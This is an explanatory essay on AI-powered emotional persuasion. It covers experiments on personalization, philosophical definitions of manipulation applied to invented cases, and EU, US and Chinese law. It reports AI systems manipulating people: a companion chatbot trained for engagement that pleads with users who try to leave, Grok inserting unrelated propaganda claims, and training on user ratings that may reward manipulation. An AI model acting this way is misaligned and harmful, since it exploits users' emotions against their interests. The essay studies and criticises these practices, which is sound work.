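Differences between people help a sender personalize messages only if the sender can detect them. Some argue that AI will make this easier, partly because assistants can now read private material. AI systems can also infer details that people have not stated. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which GPT-4 and similar models guessed people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts.

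Some indirect evidence suggests that more information about a person increases influence. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, found that giving a model only someone's previous answer changed opinions relatively little. Giving it characteristics such as religious belief had stronger effects when the model took an agreeable or disagreeable stance. The researchers hypothesize that broader profiles produce more opinion change. Tappin and colleagues' result counts against this, since adding characteristics beyond the first brought no further benefit.

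Simon and Altay argue that personal data is often incomplete or out of date, and that purchases, for example, are weak evidence of political views. They expect data from chatbots to have similar problems. Their argument is strong for voter files but weaker for an assistant that has read a user's messages from that morning. If the user has just written to a friend about a bereavement, the assistant has recent and fairly unambiguous information.

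Wrong guesses about a person can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Wrongly personalized messages did worse than generic ones in both, and correctly personalized messages raised more than generic ones in only one. The paper suggests that a message meant for someone else may seem less relevant than one meant for nobody in particular.

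Persuasion based on a person's private archive remains untested. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their inboxes or journals and randomly give each person the best generic message, one tailored to their age and politics, one tailored to their archive, or one tailored to a stranger's archive. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the person's own details made the message more persuasive or whether any detailed message would have worked as well because it is more vivid.

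### The feedback loop

A system that watches people react might not need a good profile of them at the start. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares such a system to a thermostat, in which a sensor measures the room and a controller switches the heating on or off until the room reaches a set temperature. In the AI system, the target is something a sponsor wants a person to do, the sensors are cameras, microphones or heart-rate monitors, and the controller is a generative model. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

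His example is a man in a coffeehouse wearing glasses that add realistic images to his surroundings. While he looks away, the system places a simulated couple at the next table, who start to chat about their new car. If his attention rises when they mention the engine, they talk more about performance. If it fades when they mention the sound system, they change the subject. The man never speaks to them and doesn't know that the conversation depends on his reactions.

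Rosenberg also argues that the relationship is lopsided because the platform can record which tactics worked on someone, while that person meets what seems to be a new character each time. The system can also read emotion in the person's face, but the person can't learn anything from the simulated emotion on the character's face.

Rosenberg's argument is conceptual, and the comparison with a thermostat assumes that a system can measure exactly what it is meant to control and reliably change it. Both assumptions are less certain with people. A wider pupil may show interest, surprise or a change in the light, and a persuader may have no tactic that works. In the example where people's responses are 4.5 and 3.5, even a perfect feedback loop choosing between the two messages would add only half a point.

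A loop could do better than that by generating new messages or ordering several well, neither of which the simple formula accounts for. For example, someone might respond to a story only after a joke has put them at ease.

Evidence on live measurement is only starting to appear. The brain-guided playlists did not reliably produce more chills than a fixed ranking. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines persuasion by a language model that adapts to people's physiological signals without telling them. The researchers measure how persuasive people find the AI separately from how much their attitudes change, partly because in earlier experiments on charitable giving, changing an AI's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

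A decisive experiment would give everyone the same adaptive system, but for half of them the system would respond to another person's signals instead of their own. The system would then vary its tactics equally often in both groups. The experiment should measure purchases or later opinions, because a system can raise someone's pulse without changing their mind.

### Training on what works

Companies can also learn from responses across millions of people. Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on whether it convinced users makes it more persuasive, and that ordinary training on users' ratings may accidentally reward manipulation. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion a natural and profitable use of AI that is easy to train for.

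There is good evidence that learning from people's responses can make messages more influential, but much of the improvement would be in the generic message. If a company learns from a million conversations that a certain opening works on nearly everyone, its influence rises but the gain from personalization stays the same. In the largest study of personalized arguments, personalization methods that included training on responses added an average of only 0.43 percentage points.

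The quality of the feedback also matters. Rand points out that a company selling goods through Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. Optimization should therefore help most where the response is quick and easy to count, such as a purchase or another minute in an app. A company could test this by training two systems on the same number of responses, one to learn a single best approach for everyone and the other to learn a different approach for each user.

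*Risks from AI persuasion* also gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly, so there shouldn't be easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate people. This argument may apply less to a companion app than to an advert, because people may come to trust the app more. Simon and Altay respond to that possibility by pointing to romantic partners. There is limited evidence that people change their political views much to match a partner's, and most couples seem to agree from the start because like-minded people choose each other. The comparison is useful for politics, but partners plainly influence what people buy, eat and do at weekends.

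### Repetition and resistance

In most experiments, people receive one message, but a personal assistant could send them hundreds. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe claims they have heard before. However, Simon and Altay cite a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

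Unlike the adverts, the eight-week covert experiment on basic income used conversations with a familiar assistant, and its weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found a pattern that could mean the effect builds slowly. How closely an individual message fitted someone's personality had no detectable effect on their immediate ratings, but the average level of personalization a person received was associated with 14 of 17 outcomes. People who received more personalized messages on average may have gradually come to trust the sender, or they may have been the kind of people who like such messages anyway. The design can't separate these explanations.

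Novelty could also wear off, as it seemed to with the exercise videos. Simon and Altay report that as people see a greater number of persuasive adverts, they become more sceptical of them and remember less. An experiment could test this by randomly varying the number of messages and whether they are tailored, and following people for a year. The gap in influence between tailored and generic messages should widen if tailoring helps people to trust the sender, and close if its effect is mostly novelty.

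People may also resist influence when they notice it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how easily people can detect a clumsy attempt at influence. Simon and Altay cite evidence that voters dislike excessively tailored adverts, and that such adverts can backfire when they come from a party the voter doesn't support.

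Noticing that a message is tailored does not always protect people from its influence, though. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies in which people saw pop-up warnings with political adverts that might match their personalities. The tailored adverts were still more persuasive than the others. Resistance is therefore less reliable protection than sceptics suggest, at least against mild tailoring. Nobody knows whether the same holds for messages that draw on something painful in a person's life. An experiment could test this by warning people about an advert based on a sad memory they had agreed to share.

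### Cheap messages and expensive attention

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of propaganda and fraud by lowering the cost of adapting messages to audiences, simulating people and testing different approaches. Tailoring messages with AI may therefore be profitable even when the gain is too small to cover a copywriter's fee, as with the 1.5 extra purchases per 100,000 people in the 2017 beauty campaign.

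Those who expect personalization to increase influence often point out that small effects add up. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Almog Simchon and co-authors estimated that matching political adverts to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is based on people's ratings of how persuasive the adverts were, and it compares matched adverts with mismatched ones. Tailoring could add far fewer votes.

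Sceptics reply that producing messages was never the main cost. Simon, Altay and Mercier say the main difficulty is getting people to see them, and Bengio and colleagues agree that distribution often costs more than production. A campaign still has to buy space on someone else's platform and compete for attention there. Simon and Altay add that most American campaign teams in 2024 used AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails, even though personalization was technically possible.

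The delivery argument applies to outsiders, not to platforms. A company that runs an assistant or companion app already has its users' attention and doesn't pay extra to reach them. Simon and Altay also wrote before OpenAI started selling adverts in ChatGPT. To test whether cheap tailoring helps outsiders, researchers could give several campaigns the same budget and have some spend it on many tailored versions and the others on showing one good advert to more people.

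Rivals can tailor their messages too, and if two opposing parties each gain 1 point from tailoring, their gains cancel out. Bengio and colleagues also note that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the influence of any one source. None of the experiments above let both sides tailor, though this would be easy to arrange in an online debate. But competition protects people only when someone has a reason to argue the other side, and nobody runs a campaign to persuade a lonely person to close a companion app.

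### Small groups who respond strongly

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Personalization could produce an average gain of 0.43 points by moving everyone that far, or by moving one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else. The first case would hardly matter to anyone, but the second could seriously harm thousands of people in a large audience.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticizes research on digital platforms for focusing on average effects. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on voters but did affect particular groups. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that a small, very active minority consumes most online misinformation, which they give as a reason not to worry about the general public. This is less reassuring for the minority, who are easy to find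 because they seek out such material and may be the most affected by it.

The argument also has a weakness, because someone who divides the results of a failed experiment by age, sex, region and mood will usually find a group that appears to respond, by chance alone. Researchers can guard against this by identifying the susceptible group in one set of people and then testing it in another. The experiment on personalized arguments, which had 77,000 participants, is probably large enough for a first attempt.

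Testing harmful messages on the people most likely to suffer from them would be unethical, so some of the evidence will have to come from existing records. Meta could use its Lift tests, which have randomized control groups, to check whether a small share of users accounts for most of the extra purchases of products such as gambling or diet products, and whether the same users respond again in the next test.

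## When emotional influence becomes manipulation

Even an exact measurement of how strongly a message moved people would not show whether the sender had wronged them. Funeral music makes mourners cry, and people don't consider that wrong. Charities show hungry children because donors should know what hunger looks like, and a therapist may deliberately lead a client back to a painful memory.

If every non-rational influence were manipulation, all of these would be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) gives two more examples, graphic pictures of smoking's effects and dressing up for a job interview. Treating emotions as part of reason avoids this result but doesn't settle which emotional appeals are manipulative.

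Four invented cases help to compare the answers that philosophers and lawyers have given.

- **The playlist.** Someone in a low mood asks a music service for songs to lift it, and the service generates them.
- **The charity film.** A housing charity generates a film for each viewer, set in the street where that viewer grew up.
- **The insurance advert.** A bereaved person receives an advert for life insurance in a synthetic copy of a dead parent's voice.
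- **The companion app.** A developer trains a chatbot only to prolong use. Nobody intends harm, but the chatbot learns to plead with people who say goodbye.

### Four definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Either the target is unaware of the influence, or it undermines the assumptions that would normally let them notice it. Their example is a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person tempt them openly, which is not manipulation. But friends who secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them do manipulate that person, even though the person agrees that drinking less is better.

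On this view, manipulation must be hidden and intentional, and it must succeed. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and close targeting makes the practice more worrying, but neither is required. Because success is hard to establish from outside, this definition alone would be a poor guide to real products. Susser and co-authors therefore also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They call the leaked Facebook document about insecure teenagers the clearest of their three real examples.

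Noggle's 1996 definition sets ideals for a person's state of mind. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these ideals". *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains that the ideals are the influencer's own, so a person who stirs up fear that they sincerely think justified is not manipulating anyone. Similarly, someone who repeats a false statement they believe isn't lying. The philosopher Anne Barnhill instead uses ideals that do not depend on the influencer's opinion, and adds that the influence typically goes against the target's interests.

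In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein calls an effort to influence choices manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, and he puts a scene from the television series *Mad Men* near the benign end. In the scene, an advertising man sells Kodak a campaign for its slide projector by showing pictures of his own broken family and talking about nostalgia. A personalized version of the pitch would use the customer's own pictures.

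Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" includes a moral judgment. They argue that if police may trick a kidnapper, the trick must have engaged the kidnapper's reflection sufficiently, so it could not count as manipulation. Sunstein had already answered this in a 2015 footnote, writing that the word refers to the amount of reflection, not to whether the trick is justified. By 2026 he was calling manipulation a form of trickery. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he demonstrates manipulation by telling the interviewer how dispirited he will be if people dislike his book, and mentioning his two children and two dogs.

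According to the philosopher Michael Klenk in *(Online) Manipulation*, people act manipulatively when they aim to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. He thinks hiddenness is the wrong test. He first called this disregard "carelessness" but later changed the word to "indifference" because, he writes in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested lazy people when many manipulators plan with great care.

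One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, who works in online marketing and sees more and more baby adverts as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the adverts manipulate her. He argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would end once she noticed it, and people who failed to notice would share the blame. Susser and colleagues do not count such cases as manipulation. They think someone who gives in to an open temptation has either been coerced, because the temptation was irresistible, or acted on a bad reason.

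### How the definitions handle the cases

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle (1996) | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist | No | No, unless the service thinks the sadness is fitting | Hardly | Yes, if the service cares only that the songs work |
| Charity film | If the charity hides the tailoring | If the charity thinks the feeling is misplaced | To some degree | If the charity cares only about donations |
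| Insurance advert | Doubtful, if the listener knows what it is | If the insurer thinks the feeling is misplaced | To a high degree | If the insurer cares only about sales |
| Companion app | No, without intended hiding | No, without intent | Depends on the wording | Yes, on the developer's part |

The playlist seems innocent because the listener asked for it, and three of the definitions do not count it as manipulation. Sunstein's covers efforts to influence choices, and the listener had already made the relevant choice. Under Noggle's, if the listener is sad about a death, a service that thought grief was the right response but cheered the listener up anyway would be manipulative, because it would be trying to produce an emotion that fell short of its own ideals. That result is odd, and the natural fix is to take the request into account, since wanting an hour's relief from grief is reasonable.

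Under Klenk's definition, the playlist is manipulative if the service picks whatever songs cheer the listener up and ignores whether they show the listener any reason to be cheerful. He accepts that his definition covers much of ordinary life, including many sales, because he doesn't use the word to express disapproval. But calling something manipulative in this sense tells us little about whether to object to it.

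Whether the charity film is manipulative depends on details that a viewer could not see. If the film opens by explaining that the charity chose the viewer's old street, Susser and colleagues would not object. If the viewer takes the street for a coincidence, the charity has exploited the usual assumption that everyone sees the same film. Noggle and Klenk would care more about whether the charity used the street to help people imagine losing a home or merely because that version raised more money. On their view, two charities could send identical films and only one of them would be manipulating people.

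The insurance advert is the hardest case for the hidden-influence view. The listener knows the parent is dead, the voice is synthetic and an insurer wants to sell something. Susser and colleagues could reply that the voice still creates trust in ways the listener does not notice. But they also say that people need only a rough idea of why an influence is there and how it works, as smokers have when they see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. The listener has at least that rough idea. Most people would probably object to the advert anyway, which suggests that either manipulation can be open or the advert is wrong for another reason, such as disrespect for the dead.

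Under Noggle's definition, the insurer would not be manipulating customers if its manager truly believed that love for a parent should guide the purchase, because the manager would not be trying to produce a misplaced feeling. Barnhill's definition would still count this as manipulation if the feeling were misplaced and the policy were a poor one for the customer.

### Influence without a manipulator

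The companion app is a difficult case because nobody decided that it should plead with people to stay. Its training rewarded time spent in the app, so it favoured whatever kept people there. The pleas that the audit found in real companion apps may have arisen in a similar way.

Three of the definitions refer to someone's intentions. Klenk's also requires an aim, but not to deceive or harm. Under his definition, the developer acts manipulatively because they want people to stay and don't care whether the chatbot gives them a reason to. Klenk makes the same point about a meditation app's notifications, which are manipulative if the company sends them only to raise engagement, but not if it chose them because they show users why meditating is worthwhile.

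Susser and colleagues can reach a similar verdict through their idea of a manipulative practice. Once a developer has seen records of people pleading to leave, a reasonable person would expect it to happen again, so the developer can no longer claim ignorance. But Susser and colleagues' definition of such practices still involves hidden influence, and a chatbot's plea not to go is hardly hidden. The user may not know, however, that the chatbot pleads because pleading lengthened earlier conversations.

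Whether the software itself can manipulate is a separate question. Klenk suggests that most AI systems can't aim to reveal reasons because they don't even understand cause and effect, let alone what a reason is. He was writing before today's chatbots, which can readily list reasons for logging off. A better version of his worry is that a model trained only to increase minutes of use will offer such reasons only when they don't shorten the conversation.

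*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests focusing on non-accidental influence, which can include influence by recommender systems and generative AI. The chatbot's pleading when users say goodbye fits this description, since it exists because it worked to keep them talking. A developer could check this by comparing the chatbot's farewells before and after it was trained to increase time spent, with everything else the same. If pleading became common only after that training, it would be hard to call it an accident.

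In 2025, Noggle proposed a newer theory, the Mistake Account, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Under this theory, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads people to act against their better judgment. Someone who has decided to go to bed and then answers five more messages from a pleading chatbot may be making the second kind of mistake. Similarly, in the farewell experiments, most of those who kept writing were still trying to leave. But some of them may have thought it polite to reply, and Noggle acknowledges in his encyclopedia entry that philosophers may not accept his explanation of pressure.

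### Whether the tailoring itself is wrong

One could also object to the personalization itself, whatever the message and whoever sends it. The argument has three premises:

1. Private knowledge of a person gives the sender power over them.
2. The person can't see the tailoring, so they can't allow for it.
3. The emotion has nothing to do with the choice in front of them.

One objection to the claim about power is that personal profiles have added little to persuasion in most experiments. Friends also know far more about us than any advertiser does, and we usually welcome it when they use that knowledge to comfort us. A defender can reply that no experiment gave the AI anyone's diary or private messages, and that small average effects may hide strong effects on a few people. Friends also differ from companies because we know them in return and can end the friendship. This reply gives a reason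 for caution about private knowledge but doesn't show that using it is wrong, since a family that fills in a form to get a song for their sick child also hands over private details.

One objection to the claim about hiddenness is that much tailoring is obvious, as when a song contains the listener's name. Disclosure may not help much either, because pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political adverts matched to personality. But less obvious tailoring can mislead people. Someone who thinks a film just happens to be set in their childhood street may take the coincidence as a sign that they are meant to support its cause. They also can't compare notes with other viewers, as they could with a television advert, because nobody else received that film. A warning would at least correct the false impression, even if the film moved them just as much. Susser and colleagues would then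 no longer consider the film manipulative, but Klenk might.

The emotion an advert evokes is sometimes relevant to the decision. Suppose a life insurance advert imitates the voice of the listener's dead parent, who died uninsured and left the family in debt. The listener's grief would be a reminder of a real danger, and life insurance is a sensible response to it. But the memory is a reason to consider insurance in general, and the advert uses it to sell one company's policy at one price. The voice also implies a recommendation the parent never made.

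The three premises make a good case against the insurance advert and some versions of the charity film, but they don't show that personalization is wrong in itself. The premises about hiddenness and irrelevance fail for the playlist, because the listener requested the tailoring and wanted the feeling for its own sake. Manipulation can also happen without personalization. In the farewell experiments, the manipulative replies were scripted and identical for everyone in a group. Susser and colleagues treat targeting as an aggravating factor, which fits these cases better. A hidden influence is more worrying the more closely it targets a person's particular weakness.

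### Emotions as reasons

Some emotions are responses to reasons. Fear is fitting when there is danger, guilt when one has done wrong, and pity when someone is suffering. If so, a charity that makes viewers feel pity for people in real need has helped them see something true. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia entry, making someone feel guilty is a standard example of manipulation, but it may not be manipulative if they plan to do something seriously immoral.

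Klenk uses this idea against Sunstein. He argues that people often have good reasons for feelings they never reflect on, so failing to prompt reflection can't be what makes an influence manipulative. Sunstein concedes in another footnote that some judgments, such as an immediate attraction to a person, are properly automatic, and that his definition may not cover every attempt to change them.

An emotion can be appropriate without being a reason for the choice someone attaches to it. Grief for a dead parent is appropriate, but it isn't a reason to prefer one insurer over another. An emotion can also be appropriate but too strong. Even if the need in the charity film is real, homesickness may make it seem greater than the same need on an unfamiliar street. To test this, a charity could ask donors a week later whether they still thought their gift was the right size, and compare their answers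 with those of donors who saw an ordinary film.

Manipulation is harder to judge in music because the mood it creates may not be about anything. A listener can hear sad chords without learning of anything sad, so it is unclear what would make the sadness fitting. This is harmless in a song someone chose to hear, but more troubling when sad music plays before a request for money, because the listener may mistake the mood for a judgment about the request. Sad music can also bring back sad memories, so listeners may then explain the mood by events in their own past.

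The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter rule for democratic debate, that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share. A fundraiser who cares about homelessness could follow this rule, but an insurer that imitates a customer's mother probably could not. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a chatbot, which may feel nothing.

### Where the accounts agree and part

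On all four accounts, someone can manipulate without lying, by using true statements, pictures or music. All four also allow that manipulation can benefit its target, as when friends secretly help someone drink less. According to the encyclopedia entry, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. Every account accepts open appeals, however emotional, that help people see and weigh their own reasons.

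The accounts disagree over whether an influence must be hidden, whether the influencer's intentions matter more than the target's thinking, and whose standard decides when an emotion is misplaced. Susser and colleagues, like Sunstein, treat coercion as separate from manipulation, while Klenk allows that it may be one form of it. They also differ over how strongly the word "manipulation" implies wrongdoing. Sunstein's *Manipulation* says that a manipulative act might be good, for example when it protects a spouse from serious health risks. Noggle's entry describes a common view that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it, as the audience's expectations do at a play. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because small manipulations smooth over awkwardness in everyday life.

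Shen and colleagues ask first whether something is manipulation and then whether it is wrong. They judge severity partly by how vulnerable the person is, how easily that person can undo the result, and how unequal the power is. By those measures, the insurance advert would be worse if it arrived a week after the funeral, and less serious if the customer could cancel the policy. The companion app would be worse for a lonely teenager than for an adult who uses it to pass the time, even though the software and its training are the same.

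## Laws against manipulative and exploitative media

Legislators have mostly avoided choosing a definition of manipulation. They base their bans on criteria that authorities can check more easily, such as serious harm, a child's age or the use of medical data. A personalized song that changes what someone buys is therefore usually legal, and whether an exception applies has little to do with how moving the song is.

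The closest thing to a general ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies may not sell or use AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explain how authorities should apply the article, though they don't bind courts. The Commission wants the article read narrowly because the fines are so high.

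### Technique, distortion and harm

To enforce the ban on manipulation, an authority must show that the system used a prohibited technique, that the technique materially distorted behaviour or was likely to, and that significant harm resulted or was likely to result.

The prohibited techniques are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". Subliminal techniques, such as words hidden under other sounds, escape conscious notice. Deceptive ones present false or misleading information, as in the Commission's example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Purposefully manipulative ones aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Two of the Commission's examples, background audio that makes people anxious and persuasive messages based on someone's personal data, could describe personalized media. Both are prohibited only if they lead to significant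 harm.

The ban uses the word "purposefully", but it doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. A chatbot that learnt to plead with users because pleading kept them talking could fall under the ban. Its developer has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken proper steps to prevent harm. The ban can also apply when people notice the influence but can't resist it.

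Distortion means that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but the Commission allows them to consider one particular person when the manipulation is highly tailored. This exception matters for a song about someone's childhood, which might not move the average listener.

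The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must also be significant.

The Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary advertising as manipulative in itself, even when it appeals to emotion or uses AI to match a customer's preferences. The Commission contrasts it with a system that secretly infers people's emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. It also says the ban does not cover a music platform that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, without playing too many depressing ones, because serious harm is unlikely.

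### Which vulnerabilities count

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but it must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Commission's examples include a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively, and advertising that sells unnecessary insurance to older people with declining faculties.

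Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, because the Commission regards it as something anyone may experience. The same reasoning would probably exclude grief. A well-paid 45-year-old would then get no protection from this ban in the week after a parent's funeral, when a message in the parent's voice might affect them most. The ban on manipulation could still apply.

### The insurance advert as a test case

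Suppose the invented insurance advert is now a video, shown to someone living in the EU, in which a synthetic copy of their dead mother recommends a policy.

| What an authority must show | Evidence that would help | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Internal plans to use bereavement to weaken resistance | A clear label makes deception harder to prove, and the insurer can call the advert ordinary emotional appeal |
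| Distorted behaviour | More sales, and poorer understanding of the policy, than with a stranger's voice | Usually only the insurer has the figures |
| Significant harm | Unsuitable policies that customers pay for over years | Customers may need the policy or cancel it quickly |

Suppose 20 in 10,000 people buy after hearing a stranger's voice and 30 in 10,000 after hearing their mother's. If the mother's voice deterred nobody, about 10 of the 30 bought because of it, but the sales records can't show which 10. The authority only has to show that the technique was likely to distort behaviour, so it doesn't need to identify those buyers.

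The extra sales still do not prove distortion, because the voice may only have drawn attention to a product that people needed. A better test would be to question buyers a month later about the price and terms, and to compare how many cancelled. If those who heard their mother's voice understood less and cancelled more often, the authority would have evidence that the voice had impaired their judgment.

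Harm is the easiest element for a company to dispute. A song that uses a mother's name to sell a €5 mug would not meet the threshold for harm, however cynical. A similar song that promotes online gambling every night to someone in debt might well meet it.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users, so those duties don't apply to a woman who generates a song for her grandmother. Criminals can't rely on this exemption.

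### Labels and emotion detectors

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure, whether or not anyone suffers harm. Providers of AI generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. Chatbots must make clear that they are not human. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for obviously creative work. These labels show that AI made something, but not that it was personalized for the recipient or which data was used.

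Companies that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. An app that reads a listener's heart rate to choose the next song would need to give notice, but an assistant that infers grief from an email would not. Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is usually "high-risk", which brings extra obligations. An amending regulation has postponed these obligations, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

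### Rules about the data

The EU's Digital Services Act restricts the use of personal data to target adverts, whatever the adverts contain. Online platforms may not show adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexuality, and may not show minors adverts based on any profiling. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, platforms must also disclose who paid for an advert and how it was targeted.

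The EU's highest court has widened the protection of sensitive data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with links to industry, reports that such data now includes information from which someone could infer a sensitive trait with enough likelihood. The legal list of sensitive traits does not include sadness, loneliness, extraversion, musical taste or the street where someone grew up. An advertiser could therefore repeat the 2017 personality campaigns on adults without using sensitive data, as long as the chosen Likes did not reveal a protected trait. Meta's list of chatbot topics it excludes from advertising closely follows the legal categories, which may be why it doesn't mention emotions.

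The rule also covers only online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public. A retailer that sends personalized videos by WhatsApp is not an online platform, and a private assistant may not be one either. General data protection law still applies to both, so they need a lawful basis for using personal data.

Political advertising faces much stricter limits. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target political adverts online must have collected it from the person concerned, with their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling with sensitive data and targeting people at least a year below voting age. Meta and Google stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than adapt to these rules. The regulation is far easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban on manipulation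 because an authority doesn't have to show that an advert distorted anyone's vote.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already covers much manipulative selling. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require the harm to be significant. When judging whether a practice is aggressive, courts can consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgment. A lawyer could make a reasonable case against the insurance advert on that basis.

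On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives an article-by-article account. Every trader with an online interface, not just platforms, would have to avoid designs likely to manipulate consumers. The limits on advertising to minors and on advertising that uses sensitive data would also extend beyond platforms, so they would cover the WhatsApp retailer. In some cross-border cases the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

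*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller changes that matter for companion apps and grieving customers. Continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision, and vulnerability could come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. A chatbot that pleads with a lonely user to stay could then be an unfair practice even if the user never pays.

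The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalized adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general. This might have been the proposal's most relevant rule, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the text. Adverts that target someone's loneliness would remain subject only to the general rules on unfair practices.

The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of wasted time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that has long pushed for stronger rules.

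### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The insurance advert would be deceptive if it implied that the mother had really recommended the policy. If the advert were labelled, the FTC would have to argue that it was unfair, but under the agency's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

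States have passed narrower laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. An earlier draft also targeted unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part, so the law barely addresses the tactics in the farewell audit.

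New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated people who don't resemble anyone identifiable. The WhatsApp retailer's avatar would probably need a label there. A copy of someone's mother would not count as a synthetic performer because she is identifiable, so likeness law matters more in that case. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives everyone a property right in their voice, and that right passes to their heirs for at least ten years after death. In the insurance case, the person watching the advert may be the heir, and could then sue over the use of the voice without proving manipulation.

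### China's rules on emotional AI

China has the most direct rules on emotional influence by chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures, in force since 15 July, for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also may not excessively cater to users or encourage emotional dependency.

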